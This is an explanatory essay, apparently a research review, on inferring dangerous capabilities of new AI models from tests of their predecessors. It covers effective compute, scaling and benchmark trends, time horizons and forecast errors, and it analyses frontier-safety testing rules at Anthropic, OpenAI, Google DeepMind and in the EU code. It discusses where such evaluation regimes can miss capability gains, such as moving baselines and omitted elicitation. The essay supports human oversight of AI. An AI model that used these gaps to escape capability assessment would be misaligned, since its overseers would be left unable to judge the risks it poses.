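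Distillation and synthetic data also make it unclear which compute to count. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. This is a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency only if the teacher's compute is left out. Judging a distilled model by its own training compute makes it seem far weaker than it is. Comparing it with the developer's previous small model also makes little sense, because its abilities come mostly from the teacher. A full test of the teacher is better evidence about the distilled model.

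### Gains from outside the model

Longer reasoning at inference increases the step further. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives much the same estimate as *GATE*, that ten times as much inference compute is equivalent to three to ten times as much pretraining compute. If the new model in the example reasons for ten times as long as its predecessor did in tests, and all the gains multiply, the 18-fold step becomes 54- to 180-fold.

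Ord points out that the cost of long reasoning discourages people from using it at scale. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon might need good answers to only a few questions, and so could spend far more on each one than an ordinary customer would. More models may therefore be able to give the necessary help.

*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) groups such improvements into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. Systems gain comes from tools, specialised fine-tuning and software that coordinates the model's work. Asset gain comes from resources that testers don't have, such as classified data on dangerous pathogens or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

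Their example of systems gain is Big Sleep, in which Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They illustrate inference gain with DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Testing a stronger model therefore gives less assurance about a weaker one if users can run the weaker one for longer.

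Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue that developers cannot anticipate every system that other people will build around a model, so testing before release will miss some of the gains from those systems. They want developers to ask what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, rather than look for an absolute limit on its ability. They accept that the underlying model may remain the main constraint on performance, and they want to add to model testing rather than replace it.

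The inference from predecessors depends partly on whether the old model would benefit from the same improvement. If a new tool helps both models equally, the gap between them is unchanged, but the predecessor is now closer to the threshold than when it was tested. Retesting it with the tool would correct the estimate. If the tool works only with the stronger model, as chain-of-thought prompting did in Wei and colleagues' study, retesting the predecessor won't show the stronger model's gain. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that developers add safeguards before a model's tested ability reaches a dangerous level.

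### When the measure is informative

Many of these problems are smaller when a company compares two of its own models and has changed its recipe only a little between them. The company knows exactly how much compute it used, can run both models on the same private tests, and has its own scaling curve as a baseline. For example, Anthropic's commitment to pause pretraining if its security lagged behind required little extrapolation, because the company only had to establish whether the unfinished model had caught up with a finished one.

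There is also evidence that most small changes in method have similar effects at different scales. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer and removed four improvements made since 2017, including newer ways of representing word order and scaling numbers inside the network. Without them, the model was less efficient, but its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate. So an architecture change that makes training 1.3 times as efficient in small experiments may well do about the same in the full run.

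Even if the old and new scaling exponents are almost the same, extrapolating a gain over a large increase in compute can introduce error. Suppose the old exponent is 0.150 and the new one is 0.155. The compute-equivalent gain then grows by only 5% over a fourfold increase in compute, but by 47% over a 100,000-fold increase. If a developer measures a gain of 1.8 in experiments that use a hundred-thousandth of the final compute, the true gain at full scale is about 2.6. The effective compute increase in the running example would be 5.3-fold rather than 3.6-fold.

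A developer who measures improvements separately and multiplies them will usually overestimate the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9-fold for changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes, which would multiply to 44-fold, but their combined estimate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over six years. This error is on the side of caution, because overestimating the increase in effective compute leads to more testing.

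Developers can also measure post-training gains more directly than they usually do. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run, so a developer can apply the new post-training to the predecessor and repeat the dangerous-capability tests. If the predecessor still fails by a wide margin, the developer has separated the effect of the new methods from that of the larger model. The methods might still work better on the larger model, but this experiment would be far more informative than multiplying pretraining compute by a guessed factor.

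### Two developers, one reported figure

Comparisons between developers are much weaker. Suppose developers A and B each report a threefold increase in effective compute, and their predecessors had the same loss on the same text. Developer A used its current recipe as the baseline, with a reducible loss proportional to C^−0.15. Developer B used an older recipe, with a reducible loss proportional to C^−0.10.

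A's threefold increase means that reducible loss fell by about 15%, while B's means a fall of about 10%. Measured against B's baseline, A's increase would have been 5.2-fold (3^1.5), enough to require full testing under a fourfold rule. Measured against A's baseline, B's increase would have been only 2.1-fold. A regulator who treated the two reported figures as equal would miss that A's model improved more, even though both developers calculated correctly and hid nothing.

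In practice, the companies' starting points would also differ. A model with three times the effective compute of a weak predecessor can still fall well short of the model a stronger company started from. The ratio alone is not enough to compare B's model with A's, so A's test results cannot show that B's model lacks a dangerous ability.

Companies may also count different things as efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that buys more chips, but communication between them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts all the operations that the new chips perform, it has counted the same improvement twice. The essay's author suspects that some of the large efficiency gains AI executives mention include such double-counting,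 but acknowledges having no experience of training language models.

Differences between companies can also look like progress over time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as one month of progress would imply an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold a year. More likely, the companies had different methods and data. Ho and colleagues' 2024 model assumes that software is equally good at every company at any given time. Epoch AI cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could have made their estimated growth rate up to nine times too fast.

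To make two reported increases comparable, each developer would have to disclose:

- the baseline recipe, the compute and scores of the models used to fit its curve, and how far the developer extrapolated
- the test data and the weight given to each part
- the compute used for pretraining, post-training, synthetic data and any teacher model, listed separately
- the tools and amount of computation allowed at test time, for both the predecessor and the new model
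- the uncertainty in the final figure

Companies usually keep most of this secret. Epoch AI says that outsiders often don't know a model's total training compute, let alone how much went to reinforcement learning. Data mixtures and efficiency measurements are commercially valuable, because competitors would learn from them which methods work.

Developers could avoid publishing some of these details by agreeing on a common baseline. An independent body could train a series of open models with a fixed recipe and keep a private set of tests in areas such as virology and software security. Each company would submit its model and report how much compute the open recipe would need to match it. The open series would have to be large enough to keep the extrapolation short, which would be expensive, and a steep improvement in one company's recipe would still make the figure depend on scale. But A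 and B would at least be measuring against the same baseline. Without one, an outside auditor would need confidential access to both companies' training records to check whether their threefold increases meant the same thing.

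## Observational studies: trends across released models

Outside researchers rarely see a company's training records, but they can test the models it releases. In an observational study, researchers collect scores for dozens or thousands of released models and look for patterns, without controlling how developers trained them. These models differ in training text, post-training and tools, which controlled experiments exclude as variables, so the results more closely reflect the situation of a developer with a new commercial model. But because many things change together, it is hard to tell which of them produced a gain.

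### Predicting hard tasks from ordinary benchmarks

Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a single curve of score against compute fits them badly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that all models draw on the same few underlying abilities and that families differ only in how much ability they get from their compute. For one such ability S, the proposal is

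S = θ·log(C) + ν and ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·S + α,

where C is training compute and p is the success rate on some harder task. Each family has its own θ and ν, while α and β are the same for every model.

Ruan and colleagues found the abilities by taking the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and looking for the weighted combinations that captured most of the variation. One combination, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% of it, and three captured about 97%. Within each family, the first combination rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The method can also express any model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it, which is a version of effective compute. This works even for models whose developers keep their training compute secret.

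Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 models above that limit. They tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. With this many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to forecast where the rise would come. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate. They also registered their curves in May 2024, and the curves remained accurate for 20 models collected by that September.

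They had similar success using much weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks. Coding skill was an important predictor. But the test was small, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

These forecasts start from the stronger model's own benchmark scores rather than its compute. A developer using this method would run ordinary benchmarks on the new model, then use a curve fitted to earlier models to predict its score on the dangerous task. This is safer than guessing from effective compute how much more capable the new model is. But if every earlier model scored zero on the dangerous task, there is no curve to fit. Ruan and colleagues also used only prompting and simple agent software, so their results do not cover fine-tuning or very long reasoning.

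### Practice for the test

The method assumes that a benchmark score means the same thing for every model. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that it often does not. The study compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, which looks like a large gain in efficiency.

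Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap between older and newer models shrank to half a point on each test. The newer models had apparently had more practice at this kind of question, which is legitimate, unlike seeing the test answers in advance. As a check, they fine-tuned copies of the older models only. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the original gap between older and newer models.

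The results for the weak models are more worrying for a safety argument. Without practice, every model in the Pythia family scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so it was unclear whether scaling them up would help. After practice, they followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. With 64,000 practice examples, MMLU scores among the older models began to rise at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^22. This 23-fold change is much larger than the fourfold step that would have triggered new tests of Opus 4.1. A developer who adds practice on some kind of task between two models can therefore produce a jump in scores that a compute trend would not predict.

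Equal preparation also made the trend far more regular. Straight-line fits to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after it. This agrees with the controlled experiments of Snell and colleagues and is a good reason to fine-tune both models on the same material before comparing them. The adjusted comparison may still be too narrow for developers' purposes. Practice at a multiple-choice format is harmless, but a model that has practised hacking is better at hacking, and fine-tuning the predecessor to match would hide that difference.

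### The upper edge instead of the average

An average trend suits an inability argument badly, because a good many models lie above it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated something closer to what a developer needs: the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They call this curve a capability boundary and write it as

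q(z) = y0 + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y0 is the floor and y0 + L is the ceiling. The scores themselves come from finished models, after whatever post-training people applied.

The fitting rule penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for a model above it as for one the same distance below it, so the best fit runs near the top of the data, with about 2% of models above it. Zhang and colleagues avoided using the highest score at each level of compute because it rises with the number of models people try, and a single outlier can determine it. A model built on Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 83% on the BBH reasoning benchmark, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. Such a high score may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions.

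Their data cover about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and another 2,400 that they tested themselves, with releases up to March 2026. To test whether the boundaries hold over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They then fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next period.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change between periods |
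|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Clear rise |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |

On the four benchmarks with little change, the share of later models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so at most about 4% of models exceeded it. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points. A flat line that ignored compute had an error of 3.6 points, so including compute improved the calibration only modestly. Nearly all of the newly tested models also fell under the boundaries, except in mathematics.

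In mathematics, a boundary estimated from older models can be far too low for newer ones. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of this rise may come from training on more text, since the analysis held model size fixed but not compute. Even so, post-training raised scores much more in mathematics and instruction-following than on tests of knowledge. Pretraining compute may therefore predict a dangerous ability fairly well if it depends mostly on knowing facts, but less well, as in mathematics, if developers can improve it through automatically graded practice, as they can with finding software flaws.

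The 98% level also gives less protection than it seems. If each new model has an independent 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, the chance that at least one of ten does is 18%. With a 4% chance each, it is 34%. The boundary also does not limit how far above it a model can go.

A flagship model from a leading company is also not a random draw from this population. More than 600 of the leaderboard models were versions of one small model, Llama 3 8B, many of them presumably made by people with modest resources. A company with better data and more staff should expect its model to score near the upper edge or beyond it. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they have not shown that a boundary holds for a model trained with more compute than any earlier model, as a frontier developer's would be. They also fit curves to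 some frontier models with known compute. Scores on a hard version of GPQA rose with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests showed no such pattern.

### How a capability index works

Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. A capability index gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

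1/(1 + e^(−k(A − D))),

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is its steepness. A computer estimates all three from the known scores. If one group of models took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another group took 2 and 3, the shared benchmark links the groups, even though no model took all three.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index first rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. The scale's units are arbitrary, and *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives its fixed points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 at medium effort.

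As with gains in compute, a small rise in the index can mean a large rise in score on a task with a steep curve. Epoch AI notes this effect on steep benchmarks. Suppose a predecessor has an index of 130, the new model has 135, and a dangerous task has a difficulty of 140. With a steepness of 0.1, the expected score rises from 27% to 38%, but with a steepness of 0.3, it nearly quadruples, from 5% to 18%.

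Using the index also means assuming that one number describes a model well enough. The four-axis version instead scores each model on four abilities, partly because some tests are easy for people and hard for AI. Zhang and colleagues broke their own benchmark scores into components and found that the first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. Compute may therefore predict a model's general level but be little help in predicting its particular strengths.

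Anthropic has built an internal version. A third-party page of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes it as an adaptation of Epoch's software that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. A company can make private benchmarks harder and keep their questions out of training data. But few scores link the public and private parts, so Anthropic's figures are not comparable with Epoch's, and outsiders cannot recalculate them.

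Developers can also use an index to check whether the rate of progress has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* searches for a single date at which progress speeds up, although real accelerations may be more gradual. A developer who extends last year's trend line by a few months will find a gradual acceleration harder to notice than a sudden one.

### Time horizons and their doubling time

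METR's time horizon measures ability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks and records how long they take, though for some tasks it has only estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

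An agent may still complete a task longer than its horizon. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, it has a 14% chance of completing a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, and an attacker may need only one that the agent can do. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

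In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR changed its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, leaving 228 tasks in total. It also switched to different testing software, which made only a small difference. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

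| Models included | Old task suite | New task suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196, using old results for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The choice of starting date matters more than the choice of suite, though both matter. Over two months, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by 24%, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by 60%. Over a year, the first grows 3.6-fold and the second 17-fold. An error in the estimated rate therefore matters much less to a developer who infers from a recent predecessor than to one who extends a trend for a year.

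Observers have disagreed about whether the faster rate would last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute. It also pointed out that the pace of progress on Epoch's index had roughly doubled in early 2024. This is useful but not fully independent support for the faster rate, since Epoch now includes METR's horizons among its 41 benchmarks. Commenters replied that the 80% horizons of recent models looked closer to the older, slower trend, and that noise might have inflated the latest 50% figures.

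The change of task suite also altered the estimates for individual models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. With a doubling time of 131 days, GPT-5's revision equals about 12 weeks of progress. If a company defines a capability threshold as a time horizon, a model's measured distance from that threshold can change by that much when testers improve their tasks.

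Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed human attempts at just five of these. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. If a predecessor is near that limit, a developer has no dependable starting point for extrapolating to the next model, whatever the trend.

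### The line and the single model

Researchers who fit a trend usually report the uncertainty in the fitted line. But a claim that a new model lacks a capability concerns a single model, which may lie well away from the line even if they know the line perfectly. If n models scatter around the trend with standard deviation s, the standard error of the line near the middle of the data is about s/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The standard error for predicting a single new model there is about s·√(1 + 1/n), which never falls below s.

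In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) fits a line to the scores of 34 frontier models from ten companies. It predicts a model's GPQA Diamond score as 46.4 + 0.513 × its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Actual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Near the middle of the data, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either way for the line itself, but Amin's interval for a single model is 16.2 points either way.

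Suppose a new model scores 60 on SWE-bench and the threshold on GPQA is 85. The line predicts a GPQA score of 77. Even allowing for 3 points of error, the average for models with that SWE-bench score is below the threshold, but a single model could plausibly score 93. A developer could therefore claim that the new model lacks the capability only by using the narrower interval for the average, which is the wrong one for a single model.

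Some of the scatter comes from differences between companies. When Amin predicted each company's scores from the other companies' models, the average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. A developer can remove some of this scatter by using only its own models, but individual releases differ too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13 points below the line on GPQA, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 3 points above it. GPT-5.4 moved 8 points relative to the line just because testers let it use more computation.

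Adding the trend's expected gain to the predecessor's score can give too low a forecast when the predecessor tested unusually low. Suppose it scored 8 points below the trend, and the trend rises 3 points between the two models. If the low score was peculiar to that release, the new model should return to the trend and gain 11 points. The developer would have expected a gain of 3 points, less than a third of the true gain.

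Measurement error adds to the scatter. On the new suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. On the old suite, it estimated 86 minutes for Opus 4 and 114 for Opus 4.1, the pair compared at the start, with intervals of 44 to 144 and 56 to 215. The original trend would produce that increase of a third in about 80 days, which is consistent with an ordinary small update. The intervals are too wide to confirm this, although the difference between two models on the same tasks is usually easier to measure than either model's horizon.

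### How forecasts have fared

A trend is less reliable as an upper bound if progress has often exceeded earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The public and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records in geopolitics) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

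| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours (Todd) | On track in October 2026 |

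Todd had been more optimistic than most on the first two. Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Todd gives two main reasons for the early errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misjudged low scores. On the curves that benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. So if a developer's last two models scored 2% and 4% on a dangerous task, the next equal step would reach about 8%, not 6%.

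For an inability argument, the dangerous error is to underestimate the new model. Forecast errors on different benchmarks also tend to be correlated. If overall progress is faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, programming and agents will all be too low. These errors are then close to one large error about the trend, which averaging many forecasts will not remove. A developer who treats the errors on each benchmark as independent will set too small a margin.

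This record may not apply unchanged to inferences from earlier models. Todd's formal forecasts for the end of 2026, made from August 2025, looked up to 16 months ahead, while a modest model update may come two or three months after its predecessor. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. They underestimated abilities and revenue more than these wider effects, but capability thresholds concern abilities.

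Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate how fast AI would progress, and they did so only slightly. According to Todd, what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Their forecasts would therefore have been a better upper bound on progress than superforecasters' forecasts.

A developer can apply the same check to its own past forecasts. In the earlier example, the predecessor was 20 points below the threshold and the developer expected a gain of 12. If past gains were typically one and a half times the forecast, the expected gain becomes 18, which leaves a margin of only 2 points in case the new model gains more than expected.

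## Company and regulatory rules that rely on earlier models

Companies began writing rules about how far a model could advance without new tests before most of this evidence existed. Anthropic set its limit at a fourfold increase in effective compute in September 2023, more than a year before Snell and colleagues measured how far ahead they could forecast an ability that small models lacked. The rules show how large a step companies and regulators have been willing to accept based on earlier tests, but they are not evidence that a step of that size is safe.

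The similarity of the companies' rules adds little support, because the rules have a common origin. According to FAS's *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals, the group now called METR, helped Anthropic write its first policy, and OpenAI's framework of December 2023 has much the same structure as an outline that ARC Evals published. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that later built on company frameworks.

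### A testing interval inside a safety buffer

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even if that happened during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning at a somewhat lower level of ability than the one it was worried about, and aimed for a gap between the two worth a sixfold increase in effective compute. A model that fell just short of the warning level in one round of tests could have four times the effective compute by the next round, which would take it past the warning level but not to the dangerous one. The remaining factor of 1.5 let training continue while evaluators worked. Anthropic later estimated that the effective compute of the world's best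 model grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a 1.5-fold increase takes about six weeks.

This structure is sounder than an interval alone, because it ties the permitted step to the margin. But someone has to convert a gap in ability into a multiple of compute, for instance by working out how much more help with a biological weapon a model could give after a sixfold increase. Anthropic could not do this reliably, according to an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which is included in the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and they had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence, so they relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk, on the grounds that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale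 at the time.

The review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered a substantial shortfall unlikely. But Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning gives a more than ninefold gain on many benchmarks, so on similar tasks, leaving it out could understate the model's capability by more than the whole buffer.

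### The fourfold rule of October 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic adopted the version of the rule that later applied to Opus 4.1. Under this version, staff would first run a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" under the fourfold or the six-month condition. A model that met neither condition needed "no further testing".

Those five words made the inference from earlier models a procedural rule. If a new model was a small enough step up from them, Anthropic did not have to argue that it lacked a dangerous capability. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment, but could not use this discretion to reduce testing.

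Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in this version because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to predict how large a buffer it needed. Instead, a comprehensive assessment had to show that the model was "sufficiently" far below each threshold. After that, the model's successors had the same fourfold allowance whether the model had fallen far short of a threshold or only just short. If the model was only just short, the officer could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

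Informal forecasts of the next round's results partly replaced the buffer. Staff also had to estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve. Anthropic hoped to refine these forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk, which implies that it could not yet do so. It was also unsure about effective compute as a metric and said it might switch to another.

Anthropic had also narrowed its definition of effective compute. The 2023 definition formally counted improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning techniques, though the suggested measure was loss on a test set. The 2024 definition counted only the performance of the pretrained model, and a time limit covered everything else. Suppose a new model has 3.9 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, and just under six months have passed. At Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, post-training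 multiplies the gain by about 1.7, for a total of 6.8-fold, yet the model meets neither condition for a new assessment. The same gain would have required tests under the 2023 definition, and it is larger than the buffer that Anthropic had just abandoned.

### From a number to a judgment

Anthropic did not change the trigger in the next two versions of its policy. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added the higher threshold for state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two. Version 2.2, two months later, changed only which insiders the company's security had to guard against. In 2023 Anthropic had suggested that higher levels of risk might require tests after every twofold increase, but when it wrote the higher thresholds, it kept the fourfold interval for all of them.

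Anthropic removed the number in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it presented as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models. If, between reports, it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects that report's analysis. Anthropic did not define "significantly more capable" or attach a metric to it.

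The policy used to require a comprehensive assessment of a "notably more capable" model, with four parts that included elicitation and forecasts. It now requires a published analysis of a "significantly more capable" model and lets the company choose the tests.

By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had also changed the baseline. A new model now calls for a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. The change probably came in version 3.3, in May, whose changelog mentions refined rules for updates between reports. The February wording fixed the baseline until the next Risk Report, but now each system card that analyses these risks can raise it. This brings back the chaining problem, because a series of small advances might never call for a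 separate analysis.

The regular reports limit how long this can go on. Each has a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. Even in the Risk Reports, Anthropic may reason from one model to another, since it expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping. It does something similar in its system cards. In September 2026, for example, it compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1 on biological risk and referred to its August Risk Report on misalignment.

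An advantage of the new wording is that it covers a sudden gain from post-training or tools, because it refers to what a model can do. The fourfold measure would have missed such a gain until six months had passed. But Anthropic does not specify whether the new wording means overall strength or strength in the dangerous domain.

A separate commitment avoids the moving baseline by always comparing new models with Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic launched that model, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded its capabilities. Small improvements therefore cannot add up unnoticed, though someone must still decide what counts as clearly exceeding Opus 4.5. When Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing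 so involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set the shortest interval between evaluations. In December 2023, it promised to evaluate frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", in a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this meant fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities, then testing them with and without safeguards. OpenAI also planned to test after a major algorithmic breakthrough, which is sensible because a new method can make an old estimate of effective compute wrong.

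Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI now tests every frontier model that it plans to release, with no twofold rule. It also tests an incremental update or distilled model if the gain in capability is unexpectedly large. For ordinary updates, the company presumes that the earlier findings still hold. To identify an unexpectedly large gain, it has to predict how much an update will improve the model and have a test that would reveal a larger improvement. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy.

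OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a way to reduce the burden of frequent testing. OpenAI runs automated evaluations that can keep up with rapid releases, and uses slower, more thorough studies to check that the automated ones measure the right things. If the automated evaluations are good, this is safer than skipping tests, because the new model at least gets tested.

Google DeepMind set the widest interval between tests. In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, the first version, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to build enough of a buffer into the tests to cover the gap between rounds. By February 2025 it had replaced the sixfold threshold with regular tests of its most powerful models, plus tests of any model that showed an exceptional increase over earlier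 ones. In the September 2025 version, it committed to a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. A later version of the same model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

The original intervals allowed very different increases in success rate. On the logistic curve from the section on theory, with a slope of 4, if a predecessor succeeds 2% of the time, the new model succeeds about 6% of the time after a twofold increase, 18% after a fourfold one and 31% after a sixfold one. OpenAI's twofold interval was roughly within the range of Snell and colleagues' best forecasts on all four of their benchmarks, while Google DeepMind's sixfold interval was beyond it on all four.

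### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

A provider that signs the EU's code of practice must by default complete a full risk assessment before putting a model with systemic risk on the European market. It can use earlier results to reduce this work only if it can show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for a reduced assessment of cyberattack risk but not of biological weapons risk.

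A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, been found to have acceptable risks, and had a report on it delivered to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The code presumes that providers know this much about their own models. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the assessment. This is a weakness, because nobody may have tested such a model to the code's standard.

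The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from the minor gains already mentioned.
- The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

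The provider also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

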